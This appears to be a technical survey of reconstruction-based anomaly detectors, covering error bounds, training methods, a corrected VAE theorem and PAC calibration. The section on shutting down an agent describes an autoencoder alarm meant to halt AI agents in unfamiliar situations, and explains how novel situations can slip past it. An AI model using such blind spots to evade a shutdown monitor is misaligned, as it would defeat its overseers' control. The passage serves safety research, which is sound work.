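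In a toy test with two familiar subspaces, a linear autoencoder with a two-dimensional code had an average error of 0.14 on both familiar and anomalous points, and its AUROC was 0.46. With a one-dimensional code, the average error was 1.39 on familiar points and 1.44 on anomalous points, and the AUROC was 0.42. A ReLU network with a two-dimensional code had average errors of 0.24 on familiar points and 1.62 on anomalous points, and it separated the two groups perfectly.

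Yamaç and colleagues also prove that the union is the best of all ranges that contain every familiar input, because adding points to a range can only bring anomalies closer to it. This result concerns the distance from an input to the range. The reconstruction error equals that distance only if the network maps the input to the nearest point in its range, and otherwise the error is larger. Their theory assumes this ideal mapping, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

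### Push-pull training and its local bound

To keep the range narrow, Yamaç and colleagues add a penalty computed from deliberately damaged familiar inputs. Take a familiar input x, add a perturbation of size δ to get x̃, and let x̂ be the network's reconstruction of x̃. The penalty is

‖x̂ − x‖ + max(0, αδ − ‖x̂ − x̃‖)

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input, and the second pushes it away from the damaged input until the distance between them is at least αδ. When α = 0, only the first term has an effect, and the penalty is that of a denoising autoencoder.

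Their Lemma 1 turns small penalties into a lower bound on the score. If the pull term is at most ε_pull and the push term at most ε_push, then

s(x̃) ≥ max(δ − ε_pull, αδ − ε_push)

The push part follows from the definition of the penalty, and the pull part follows from the triangle inequality. The damaged input x̃ is δ away from x, and its reconstruction is within ε_pull of x, so x̃ and its reconstruction are at least δ − ε_pull apart. For example, with δ = 3, ε_pull = 0.5 and a threshold of 2, the damaged input scores at least 2.5, so the detector flags it. This bound on the reconstruction error doesn't need the nearest-point assumption, which Yamaç and colleagues require because they state the combined bound for the distance to the range.

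This proves detection only for that one damaged input. Yamaç and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is local to the sampled perturbations. It also applies to each pair separately, so a low average penalty doesn't establish it for every sample. A larger α doesn't make the guarantee much stronger. If the range covers the familiar union and the network maps inputs to nearest points, αδ − ε_push cannot exceed δ plus the distance of x from the union. Setting α to 3 then mostly increases ε_push. In their experiments, performance levelled off at an α of 2 or 3.

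They repeated Bouman and Heskes's experiment, treating the digits 4, 5 and 7 as familiar and all others as anomalies. The original two-number code gave an AUROC of 0.866, and a nine-number code raised it to 0.893. Push-pull training alone added little, reaching 0.897, while denoising reached 0.895. They then trained a second autoencoder with push-pull inside the code space of the first, which raised the AUROC to 0.909. Two additions to the training raised it to 0.929.

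To see which anomalies each autoencoder catches, a detector was calibrated to raise an alarm if either the image error or the second autoencoder's error on the code is too high. Its combined false positive rate was about 5%.

| Anomalous digit | Flagged by image error | Missed by both errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 39.6% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 58.1% | 36.4% |
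| 8 | 87.6% | 11.7% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 87.0% |

This detector misses about 28% of anomalies if all seven digits are equally common, but 87% if P_out produces only 9s. A handwritten 9 can be close to a 4 or a 7 pixel by pixel, so a pixel-based distance gives it a low score. The extra error on the code helps mainly with 1s, which the first autoencoder can reconstruct from strokes it learned for familiar digits.

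On CIFAR-10, the full method had an average AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.690 for a plain autoencoder. For this comparison, Yamaç and colleagues chose which version of each network to keep using validation data that included real anomalies, so the result doesn't depend on familiar data alone.

### A VAE that prefers blurred photographs

In another experiment, Yamaç and colleagues tested whether reconstruction error can detect damaged photographs. One detector was the pretrained VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They didn't retrain it on their own clean images, so its result applies to a general-purpose image compressor. Its mean squared error was nearly nine times lower on the most strongly blurred video frames than on the sharp originals. Blurring removes the fine detail that this VAE reconstructs badly and leaves smooth areas that it reconstructs well.

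The AUROC was 0.035. Since the detection rate never falls as the FPR rises, a detector with AUROC A detects at most A/(1 − α) of the unfamiliar inputs at an FPR of α. At an FPR of 5%, this VAE therefore misses at least 96% of the blurred frames.

A plain autoencoder with a code three-quarters the size of the image reconstructed both sharp and blurred frames almost perfectly, and its AUROC was 0.57. With push-pull training, the same network reached 0.999, although its training perturbations included artificial blur. Its AUROC averaged 0.95 on rain images and 0.97 on underwater images, neither of which appeared in training. In those tests, however, the clean images came from a different, higher-resolution collection, so the scores may partly reflect differences in content or sharpness.

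### When better reconstruction means worse detection

Builders with no anomalies to test on often choose the VAE that best reconstructs held-out familiar inputs. Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-off in VAE-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, show that a VAE chosen this way can be a poor detector. They trained β-VAEs on PET brain scans of healthy people, then altered healthy test scans to imitate the reduced metabolism of Alzheimer's disease, so they knew exactly which voxels (three-dimensional pixels) were abnormal.

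Across twelve combinations of β and code size, the less constrained models reconstructed healthy scans better but were worse at locating the simulated damage. In a closer comparison with 64-number codes, raising β from 1 to 50 increased the mean squared error on healthy scans from 0.00114 to 0.00126. Average precision, which measures how well the error map ranks damaged voxels above healthy ones, rose from 48% to 56%. The model with β = 1 had the lowest reconstruction error in this comparison but was the worst detector.

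To locate damage, the VAE must replace it with healthy-looking tissue so that the difference stands out. A less constrained code can carry some of the damage through to the reconstruction. Senellart and colleagues reduced the conflict with a Sparse VAE, which adds noise to the code in proportion to its size and so discourages the decoder from relying on numbers it doesn't need. Its average precision was also 56%, with an error of 0.00120. Across 30 random seeds, its average precision varied less than a β-VAE's, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points compared with 3.3.

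These results concern locating simulated damage within a scan. When Senellart and colleagues scored whole scans of 50 real patients and 50 healthy people, every model had an AUROC between 0.806 and 0.81, with no significant differences. This is weak evidence of a trade-off for a detector that accepts or flags an entire input. The linear example also shows why there is no general rule, since a higher β helped with shifts along the axis but hurt with shifts off it.

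Particle physics provides a clearer case for whole inputs. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes an autoencoder trained on simulated jets (sprays of particles) from top-quark pairs to flag jets that contain hypothetical dark-matter particles. Its AUROC rose early in training, then fell to about 0.5 as the reconstruction error on familiar jets approached its minimum.

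Making the code smaller does not always fix this problem. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) recommends compressing the code as far as possible while still reconstructing familiar data well. But when the CMS Collaboration reduced the code from six numbers to five, four, three and finally two, the detector still failed.

### Normalised autoencoders

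A more direct remedy is to make good reconstruction a limited resource. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, turn an autoencoder's reconstruction error E(x) into a probability density. In the form the CMS Collaboration uses, it is

p(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Ω

where Ω is the integral of e^(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, so that the total probability is 1. Training maximises the probability of the familiar data, which means minimising the average of E(x) + log Ω. If the network reconstructs a large unfamiliar region well, Ω grows and familiar inputs become less probable, so training now penalises a large blind set.

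Ω is intractable, but training needs only the gradient of its logarithm, which equals minus the average gradient of E over samples from p. Training therefore lowers the error on familiar inputs and raises it on these samples, called negative samples. To find them, the algorithm starts from some input and repeatedly moves it towards lower error, adding a little random noise at each step. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for blind spots, and this procedure does so automatically throughout training.

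The method can be unstable. In the CMS Collaboration's first attempt, the training objective kept improving as the errors on the negative samples grew without limit. A modified objective stopped this, but after about 4,000 passes through the data the network began to reconstruct unfamiliar regions again. The value of the objective did not reveal this failure, because the average errors on familiar and negative samples remained equal.

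The CMS Collaboration then trained the network to minimise the *Wasserstein distance* between the familiar data and the negative samples. This distance is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. This training method takes into account both where the negative samples are and their errors. Training became stable, and detection was best when the distance was lowest, so the builder could decide when to stop training without examples of anomalies. The method worked even when every hidden layer was wider than the input.

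Normalisation also implies a bound on the size of the blind set. With a threshold t on E, the density is at least e^(−t)/Ω everywhere in the blind set. The total probability is 1, so

volume of the blind set ≤ Ω·eᵗ

For PCA on unbounded inputs, Ω is infinite, so the bound is vacuous. If Ω is finite and known, the bound can limit misses, assuming P_out isn't too concentrated, as with the factor K earlier. But training estimates only the gradient of log Ω, not the value of Ω that the bound requires.

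The jets had only eight features each. The sampling error of the Wasserstein distance can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) for n samples in d dimensions, so halving it can take 256 times as many samples when d = 8. For larger inputs, the CMS Collaboration suggests an approximation that takes less computation by comparing the two sets along random one-dimensional projections. It also warns that the method can fail if the training data contain anomalies or if the sampler misses part of the model's distribution.

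### Shutting down an agent when its input compresses badly

In an online discussion of AI safety, one participant proposed using this kind of alarm to stop AI agents from acting in situations unlike their training. An autoencoder would compress each observation, and if too much of it was incompressible, a simpler controller would stop the agent safely. In the example, a factory robot drops a part and opens an emergency exit while trying to retrieve it. Daylight, sky and buildings don't fit a code learned from factory scenes, so the reconstruction error would be large and the robot would halt.

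Another participant replied that the worry about such agents is that some of what they learn carries over to new situations, and an autoencoder's ability to compress may carry over too. Suppose someone installs a new machine with AI features on the factory floor, and the robot has never worked alongside another AI. That difference matters, but the machine may look and move enough like familiar equipment for the autoencoder to compress it well. In the linear example, the open door resembles a shift off the main axis, while the new machine resembles a shift along it.

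The reply also argues that even if the training data cover every code, a new situation may compress to a code that means something else to the agent. A robot that encodes the new machine as a familiar one would respond to it as the familiar one, without raising an alarm. This answers a possible defence of the proposal, that a small enough code leaves no room for situations the training data didn't cover.

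The first participant then suggested also having the agent predict its next observations and stopping it when prediction errors accumulate. This could catch a machine that looks ordinary but behaves unexpectedly. Mittag and colleagues describe a related option for reinforcement learning agents, in which the autoencoder reconstructs transitions or short stretches of behaviour instead of single states. Either approach would change which situations are in the blind set, but a dangerous situation that unfolds predictably could still be among them.

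## Conditions on the network and the data that bound missed detections

To bound misses, a proof has to show that P_out puts little probability in the blind set. The simplest way uses only the decoder. Every reconstruction g(f(x)) is an output of the decoder, so the reconstruction error is at least the distance from x to the nearest output:

s(x) ≥ dist(x, G), where G is the set of all decoder outputs g(z)

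The detector therefore flags any input farther than t from G, even if the encoder is badly trained or samples its codes at random. If P_out puts probability 1 − β on inputs that far from G, the FNR is at most β.

For example, a detector might use a VAE for images of 28 × 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and a threshold of t = 3. Two such images whose average brightness differs by Δ are at least √784·Δ = 28Δ apart. If no decoder output has an average brightness above 0.3, the detector flags every image with an average brightness above 0.41. Its miss rate is then zero for any P_out that produces only images above that brightness, and the builder can know this without samples from P_out.

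The builder has to prove the figure of 0.3, for example by decoding a fine grid of codes. Suppose the code has two numbers and lies within 6 of the origin, and the decoder has a Lipschitz constant of 10. About 100,000 codes are enough to find the maximum brightness to within 0.01. If the code has 20 numbers, the same method needs nearly 10^60 codes.

The bound is useful only if G is far from unfamiliar inputs. A bottleneck limits the number of dimensions of G but not its location, and the join-blind autoencoders described earlier had ranges that were too broad. *MaRS* (2026), a detector that reconstructs the features of a pretrained network, treats its autoencoder as a projection onto the set of familiar features. If the autoencoder were exactly that projection, dist(x, G) would be the distance from x to the familiar set, and a gap wider than t between familiar and unfamiliar inputs would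 rule out misses.

According to the CMS Collaboration, a detector would ideally give every input whose density under P_in is at most some τ a reconstruction error of at least some τ_r. Ordinary training does not enforce this. If the condition held and the detection threshold were below τ_r, the detector could miss only inputs whose density under P_in is above τ, so the FNR would be at most the probability that P_out assigns to those inputs.

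### Codes confined to a ball

More can be proved if every code lies within a distance R of the origin. Let L be the decoder's Lipschitz constant. No output is then farther than LR from g(0), the output for the zero code, and the triangle inequality gives

s(x) ≥ ‖x − g(0)‖ − LR

The detector therefore flags every input farther than LR + t from g(0).

Encoders do not normally keep their codes inside a ball, but a builder can clip them by moving any code outside the ball to the nearest point on its surface. *A unified framework for learning with nonlinear model classes* (2023) gives a suitable radius. If the prior is a standard Gaussian in k dimensions, a ball of radius R = √k + √(2 ln(1/ε)) contains at least 1 − ε of its probability. For k = 20 and ε = one in a million, R is about 9.7. If the codes of familiar inputs roughly follow the prior, clipping changes few of their scores, and calibrating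 the detector after clipping keeps the bound on false alarms.

Clipping the code can greatly shrink the blind set. In the linear VAE from the previous section, limiting the code to values between −4 and 4 moves the farthest unflagged point on the main axis from 196 to about 42. This limit changes the scores of fewer than 1 in 10,000 familiar inputs.

The guarantee still covers only inputs farther than LR + t from g(0). Any familiar input that the detector accepts lies within that distance, so the guarantee starts no closer than the farthest accepted familiar input. It does not cover the space between clusters of familiar inputs. For images it may cover nothing, because two 28 × 28 images can be at most 28 apart. With R = 9.7 and t = 3, LR + t is below 28 only if L is below about 2.6.

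*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing L exactly is NP-hard, even for two-layer ReLU networks. For three layers, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that even approximating L within any constant factor is NP-hard.

An upper bound on L is enough, because overestimating L weakens the guarantee without invalidating it. The method that needs the least computation bounds each layer separately and multiplies the results. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), this bound can be loose. If each of five layers contributes a twofold overestimate, the final bound is 32 times too large. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes strict upper bounds, scales to deep networks, and gives tighter bounds when the network's inputs are confined to a small region. A decoder's inputs are confined to the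 ball of codes, although that ball may not be small. Methods that estimate L by sampling gradients are often more accurate, but they can underestimate L, so they cannot prove a bound on missed detections.

### Unfamiliar inputs that are spread out

An L-Lipschitz decoder also limits how much of the input space lies near its outputs. *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2017) uses the fact that (4LR/δ)^k balls of radius δ are enough to cover all outputs from a radius-R ball of k-dimensional codes. Every input in the blind set is within t of an output, so balls of radius t + δ around the same centres cover the blind set.

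For 28 × 28 images, take k = 20, R = 9.7, L = 10, t = 3 and δ = 1. The cover needs about 10^52 balls, but each ball of radius 4 in 784 dimensions has a volume of about 10^−181. The blind set therefore fills less than 10^−129 of the space of possible images. If P_out produces uniform random pixel noise, the miss rate is also below 10^−129.

The bound also applies to more concentrated distributions, but it weakens quickly. If P_out varies each pixel independently over only a fraction w of its range, the bound grows by a factor of w^−784 and exceeds 100% once w falls below about 0.68. Real photographs are far more concentrated, so the bound rules out missed detections for noise but not for photographs of the wrong object.

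### The likelihood-path theorem

One theorem about VAEs aims at inputs closer to the familiar data. It comes from an earlier version of *Inference, Fast and Slow* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024), a paper about which of a VAE's internal quantities a detector should use. The theorem compares a familiar input x with an unfamiliar input y, and has four premises:

1. **Separation.** After discarding a fraction ε_in of P_in and ε_out of P_out, the remaining parts are at least m_inter apart. The paper calls the distance between these parts the *essential distance*. Two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means of −6 and 6 overlap everywhere, but discarding 0.3% of each leaves a gap of 6.
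2. **Good reconstruction of familiar inputs.** No familiar input has a reconstruction error above m_intra, which is less than half of m_inter.
3. **A co-Lipschitz encoder.** For any ball of codes, the inputs that the encoder sends into it form a set whose diameter is at most K times the ball's diameter, plus k. In other words, inputs with nearby codes are themselves near each other: ‖x − y‖ ≤ K‖f(x) − f(y)‖ + k.
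4. **A Lipschitz decoder.** The decoder's Lipschitz constant L is at most K.

As printed, the theorem requires the first two premises and only one of the others. Here f(x) includes the standard deviations of the encoder's distribution as well as its means. With probability at least 1 − ε_in − ε_out over the draw of x and y, at least one of these is supposed to hold:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≥ (m_inter − k)/K

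s(y) ≥ (1 − L/2K)·m_inter − m_intra + kL/2K

So either the two codes are far apart or the VAE reconstructs the unfamiliar input badly. (The printed theorem requires the means and the standard deviations each to differ by this much, but the proof supports only the combined difference used here.)

### Checking the constant

The triangle inequality gives a similar result directly. Let D be the distance between the two codes. Going from y to its reconstruction, from there to the reconstruction of x, and finally to x gives

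‖x − y‖ ≤ s(y) + L·D + s(x)

Since x and y are at least m_inter apart and s(x) is at most m_intra,

s(y) ≥ m_inter − m_intra − L·D

If the first alternative fails, D is less than (m_inter − k)/K, and therefore

s(y) > (1 − L/K)·m_inter − m_intra + kL/K

This version has L/K where the paper has L/2K. With m_inter = 10, m_intra = 1, K = 2, L = 1 and k = 0, the first alternative in both versions is that the codes are at least 5 apart. The second is an error of at least 6.5 in the paper's version, but only above 4 in this one.

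A one-dimensional example shows that the paper's version is wrong. Let the only familiar input be 0 and the only unfamiliar input be 10, with encoder f(x) = 0.49x and decoder g(z) = z + 1. Then L = 1, the familiar input has an error of 1, and the premises hold with the numbers above. This encoder is not co-Lipschitz with K = 2, but the decoder premise is enough for the printed theorem. The codes are 4.9 apart, and the unfamiliar input's reconstruction is 5.9, an error of 4.1. Both of the paper's alternatives fail, while the version with L/K holds.

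The extra factor of 2 comes from the proof's treatment of encoders that are not co-Lipschitz. For such an encoder, some ball of codes contains the codes of two inputs that are too far apart. The proof places the familiar input's code at the centre of that ball, so the other code is at most one radius away, or half the diameter. But the definition guarantees only that one such pair exists. The pair need not consist of a familiar and an unfamiliar input, and neither code has to be at the centre. The proof nevertheless applies the result to every pair. Halving the code distance in the first alternative could preserve the L/2K. In the example, either the codes would then be at least 2.5 apart or the error would be above 6.5.

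The difference matters most when K is close to L. According to the paper, they should be of similar size, because the decoder of a good VAE has to stretch distances about as much as the encoder shrank them. If K and L are both 2 in the example, the paper's version gives an error of at least 4, while the corrected version gives only an error above −1, which is always true.

### Why reconstruction error alone gets no guarantee

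The derivation does not use the co-Lipschitz premise. It shows that, for a given separation, the reconstruction error must be larger when the two codes are closer. If the encoder is co-Lipschitz, the codes are always far apart, so the first alternative holds and the theorem does not bound the error.

The network that copies every input satisfies both network premises with K = L = 1 and k = 0, and its codes for familiar and unfamiliar inputs are as far apart as the inputs themselves. The theorem therefore holds for this network even though every reconstruction error is zero.

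### How realistic the premises are

The theorem assumes that every familiar input has a reconstruction error of at most m_intra. The paper checks this by reconstructing test images, but the largest possible error can't be determined from a sample. With 1,000 held-out images, the probability that a new familiar image has a larger error than all of them is at most 1/1,001 on average, but that error could be any size. A safer assumption would be that at least 99.9% of familiar inputs have an error of at most m_intra, which would lower the theorem's probability by at most 0.1 percentage points.

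A compressing encoder cannot be co-Lipschitz on the whole input space. *On fiber diameters of continuous maps* (Landweber, Lazar and Patel, 2015) proves that any continuous map from n dimensions to m < n dimensions sends some pairs of arbitrarily distant points to the same output. The proof uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which implies that any such map gives the same value to two opposite points on an m-dimensional sphere of radius M in the input space. These points are 2M apart, and M can be arbitrarily large. The likelihood-path paper cites this result only to show that some continuous maps are not co-Lipschitz, but it applies to every continuous map to fewer dimensions.

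Limiting pixel values does not remove the problem entirely. For 784 pixels between 0 and 1 and an encoder that outputs 20 means and 20 standard deviations, the largest sphere that fits has a diameter of about 4.4. At least two images that far apart must therefore have identical encoder outputs.

This need not matter if the condition holds for pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee*, train for a related property by penalising pairs of distant training points whose codes are too close together and encouraging the encoder to neither stretch nor shrink small distances by more than a factor κ. However, they impose these conditions only on the surface where the familiar data lie, so an unfamiliar input off the surface can still share its code with a familiar one. They report that their autoencoder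 is robust to distribution shift, by which they mean different sampling from the same surface.

It can help a reconstruction detector if a familiar and an unfamiliar input have the same code. Both inputs then have the same reconstruction, so at least one has an error of at least half the distance between them. If the familiar input's error is smaller than that, the unfamiliar input's error must be at least that large.

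The premise about m_inter and ε_out is the hardest to check because it concerns P_out, so in-distribution data cannot confirm it. The same is true of the gap between supports in the earlier learnability results.

### A detector with two tests

The derivation does support a detector that looks at codes as well as errors. Store N familiar inputs x_1, …, x_N, each with a known reconstruction error of at most e. Flag a new input y if s(y) > t or if its code is farther than a from every stored code. If the detector accepts y, then some stored x_i has a code within a of f(y), and the triangle inequality gives

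‖y − x_i‖ ≤ t + L·a + e

If r is the right-hand side and P_out puts probability 1 − β on inputs farther than r from every stored input, the FNR is at most β. This version needs only an upper bound on L, not a co-Lipschitz encoder or a bound on the errors of familiar inputs that the builder has never seen. With t = e = 1, L = 1 and a = 5, r is 7, so the detector catches every unfamiliar input that is 10 away from the familiar data.

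The nearest-neighbour detector from the learnability results uses no network and accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training sample. Landweber and colleagues' result is no obstacle to this detector or the two-test detector, since both store actual familiar inputs. With τ = r and the same stored samples, the nearest-neighbour detector accepts everything that the two-test detector accepts, so its misses have the same bound. The two-test detector may catch more unfamiliar inputs close to the familiar data, and it compares short codes instead of whole images. But it can raise more false alarms, for instance when a new familiar input has an unusual code. Held-out familiar data can be used to measure those false alarms, and conformal calibration can be used to choose the value of a for a given t.

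### The likelihood-path experiments

Unlike this detector, the method tested in the likelihood-path paper uses the reconstruction error and the lengths of the mean and standard-deviation vectors, rather than comparing codes with each other. It uses lengths because familiar codes appeared to concentrate near the surface of a sphere, so a code far from them was expected to have an unusual length. But a code on the opposite side of the sphere from a given familiar code has the usual length, despite being far from it. The paper's proof that lengths inherit the guarantee does not account for this case, so the theorem does not cover the tested method even with the corrected constant.

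The outlier-detection algorithm COPOD then learns the usual combinations of the three numbers from familiar data. One variant takes all three numbers from a single VAE. The other uses two VAEs because, under the theory, a large code helps to keep the codes of different inputs apart, but a small code helps to keep the decoder's Lipschitz constant low. It takes the reconstruction error from a VAE whose code has at most five dimensions, and the two lengths from a VAE whose code has thousands.

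With CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data, the AUROCs were:

| Unfamiliar images | ELBO | Reconstruction error with COPOD | All three numbers, one VAE | All three numbers, two VAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs of other classes | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 mirrored left to right | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 turned upside down | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

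The SVHN result was among the best at the time. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the paper reports the best test AUROC among its experiments, and choosing the best requires OOD data. On CIFAR-100, an AUROC of 0.62 means the detector misses at least 35% of the OOD images at an FPR of 5%. Mirrored photographs are hard to detect for a different reason. A mirrored dog is about as plausible as the original, so the two distributions are nearly the same and any detector must miss most of the mirrored images.

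Even the success on SVHN may not support the theorem. The ELBO's AUROC of 0.08 repeats the failure of density models on house numbers described earlier, probably because the VAE reconstructed these simpler images better than familiar photographs. COPOD can flag unusually low errors as well as unusually high ones. If it detected the house numbers because their errors were too low, the result does not fit the theorem's second alternative, which predicts large errors. A plain threshold on s(x) would then have missed most of the house numbers.

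The advice about code size also has mixed support. The length of the means alone gave an AUROC of 0.45 with a 10-dimensional code, 0.22 with 100 dimensions, 0.76 with 3,096 and 0.59 with 5,000.

The 2024 version by Huang and colleagues still reports state-of-the-art detection, but its abstract presents the approach as a principle for choosing statistics and no longer mentions provable guarantees. Comparing it with newer methods is difficult because results for the same method vary so much between papers. Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.802 for an older method, DoSE, which the likelihood-path paper lists at 0.97. The 0.946 they report for their own flow-based detector on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is therefore hard to compare with the figure of 0.99.

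On CIFAR-100, changing the input space made a larger difference. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89 with a diffusion model trained on the features of a pretrained image classifier instead of on pixels. The distance bounds above also apply to a VAE that reconstructs such features, if the builder measures m_inter, L and t in feature space. The bounds would then limit misses only for unfamiliar inputs whose features are far from those of familiar inputs, and the classifier may map a new kind of object to nearly the same features as a familiar one.

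## Bounding missed detections with samples of unfamiliar data

The distance bounds need a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which familiar data cannot confirm. A builder who has samples of what the detector should catch can count misses instead. Suppose that the network and threshold are fixed, and that the detector flags all of 59 independent samples from P_out. If its FNR were above 5%, the chance of 59 alarms would have been below 0.95^59, which is just under 5%. The builder can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the FNR is at most 5%. For other targets, a sample without misses must contain at least ln δ / ln(1 − ε) anomalies. If the detector misses some of them, the binomial tail used earlier for false alarms gives the required sample size:

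| Misses in the sample | Anomalies needed to show FNR ≤ 5% | Anomalies needed to show FNR ≤ 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

These numbers do not depend on the size of the images or the quality of the VAE. The builder has to choose the sample size in advance, because adding anomalies after each miss until the result passes would raise the chance of a wrong conclusion above 5%.

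### Two thresholds and the zone between them

The same anomalies can also set the threshold. Li, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Wrap*, describe a method that adds PAC guarantees to any detector with an anomaly score. It computes two thresholds from labelled data:

- t_FP comes from familiar inputs. Any threshold at or above it has an FPR of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.
- t_FN comes from anomalies. Any threshold at or below it has an FNR of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

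With 59 anomalies and ε = δ = 5%, t_FN is the lowest score among them. With more anomalies, the method can set t_FN above the few lowest scores.

If t_FP is at most t_FN, every threshold between them meets both targets. If t_FP is higher, no single threshold is guaranteed to meet both, and scores between the two are ambiguous. In the earlier example, where the score was |u| and u had a mean of 0 for ID inputs and 3 for OOD inputs, t_FP would be 1.96 and t_FN about 1.36 with unlimited data. About 13% of ID inputs and 10% of OOD inputs score between these two values.

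PAC-Wrap can abstain on ambiguous inputs, and an abstention counts as neither a miss nor a false alarm. But someone still has to decide how to handle those inputs. In the example, accepting them all raises the FNR to 15%, while flagging them all raises the FPR to about 18%.

If abstaining is not an option, PAC-Wrap raises ε by 10 percentage points at a time until the thresholds cross, then picks a threshold between them. The paper's proof treats the final ε as fixed in advance, but the data determine where the search stops. An unlucky sample of anomalies that puts t_FN too high also makes the thresholds cross sooner. Dividing δ by the number of levels the search might try would repair the proof. With ten levels, the 5% level would then require at least 104 anomalies instead of 59.

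### How PAC-Wrap performed

Li and colleagues first checked the two thresholds separately, on synthetic data and on medical records of thyroid patients. They drew 4,000 random calibration sets in each setting, and the error rates exceeded 5% for fewer than 5% of them, as the theory predicts.

The PAC-Wrap paper also compares its method with a conformal method that bounds only the average error. The task was to tell handwritten 8s, treated as anomalies, from 0s, 6s and 9s, with 170 anomalies for calibration. The conformal method had an average false negative rate (FNR) of 5.1%, but its FNR exceeded 5% for more than half of the calibration sets. PAC-Wrap had an average FNR of 2.0%, and its FNR exceeded 5% for fewer than 2% of calibration sets. However, PAC-Wrap left 35% of inputs ambiguous, compared with 22% for the conformal method.

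An average guarantee needs fewer anomalies. If the threshold is the lowest score among 19 anomalies, a new one scores below it with probability 1/20, so the average FNR is 5%. With 95% confidence, however, the FNR of that particular detector is only known to be below about 15%. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of a camera-based fire alarm and reviews both average and high-probability guarantees. Fires are a favourable case because the builder knows what the alarm should catch and can collect examples.

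Guaranteeing both error rates without abstaining proved much harder. Li and colleagues applied PAC-Wrap to DevNet, a neural network that learns from a few labelled anomalies. On a collection of celebrity photographs in which bald people counted as anomalies, ε had to rise from 5% to 15%. It rose to 25% on census records and 35% on records of marketing calls. The measured rates stayed below these limits, at 10% and 12% for the photographs, for example. (The printed overall error rates make sense only if the table's FNR and FPR columns are swapped, so it is unclear which rate was which.)

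The results on time series were weaker still. For spacecraft telemetry with 30 to 40 labelled anomalies, Li and colleagues started from ε = δ = 10% and ended with ε at 40% or 50%. On data from internet servers, ε reached 60% or 80%. For comparison, tossing a coin for each input would give an FPR and an FNR of 50%.

### Recovering the anomalies' scores from a mixture

Labelled anomalies are often unavailable, but a detector's builder may have unlabelled data that contain some. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a survey of freshwater insects. Scientists have a clean set of known species, and each new catch also includes some unknown ones. They may be able to estimate the share of unknown species from experience.

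Call this share α, which here is not a target false-alarm rate. Let F_0(t), F_a(t) and F_m(t) be the fractions of familiar inputs, anomalies and the mixture that score at most t. Then

F_m(t) = (1 − α)F_0(t) + αF_a(t)

F_a(t) = (F_m(t) − (1 − α)F_0(t)) / α

F_a(t) is the FNR at threshold t, and the second line expresses it in terms of two quantities that the builder can estimate without labels. The algorithm estimates F_a(t) with t set to each observed score, then chooses the highest threshold at which the estimate is at most a target q.

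Suppose α = 0.1, and 95% of clean inputs and 86% of the mixture score at most t. The estimated FNR is (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 5%. If sampling error had raised the 86% to 87%, the estimate would have been 15%. Dividing by α multiplies errors in F_m by ten and errors in F_0 by nine.

Liu and colleagues bound these errors with the DKW inequality. If both empirical fractions are within e of the truth at every threshold, the estimate of F_a is within e(2 − α)/α. Their theorem therefore requires, for each of the two samples,

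n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting FNR is at most q + ε. For ε = δ = 0.05, the first two factors multiply to about 2.18, and the third is 400. When α = 0.1, the last factor is 19² = 361, so each sample needs about 315,000 points. When α = 0.01, the last factor is 199², so each sample needs about 35 million points.

With q = 5%, these samples guarantee an FNR of at most 10%. To guarantee 5%, the builder could set q and ε to 2.5% each, which quadruples the number of samples. If an expert can recognise anomalies, labelling requires far fewer samples. Inspecting about 590 points from the mixture would yield 59 anomalies on average at α = 0.1, and the same yield would take about 5,900 points at α = 0.01.

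The theorem is loose, however. In an experiment with α = 0.1 and 10,000 points per sample, it would have required about 860,000 points to guarantee the accuracy that the algorithm achieved. The data had nine Gaussian features, and each anomaly had three or four of them shifted by three standard deviations. An isolation forest supplied the scores. With a target FNR of 2%, the average results over 100 runs were:

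| Share of anomalies in the mixture | FNR with 100 points per sample | FNR with 10,000 points per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.0% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 2.1% |

The number of anomalies in the mixture matters most. A sample of 100 points with α = 0.01 contains one anomaly on average, and often none.

### Why a poor detector keeps the guarantee

The theorem holds even if the score is uninformative. If the score is a random number, a detector can catch 95% of anomalies only by flagging 95% of all inputs, so the FNR is 5% and the FPR is 95%. Calibrating the same score on familiar data gives an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 95%.

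A reversed score causes even more false alarms. The Stable Diffusion VAE that reconstructed blurred video frames better than sharp ones had an AUROC of 0.035. To catch 95% of the blurred frames, a detector using this score would have to flag at least 96% of the sharp ones.

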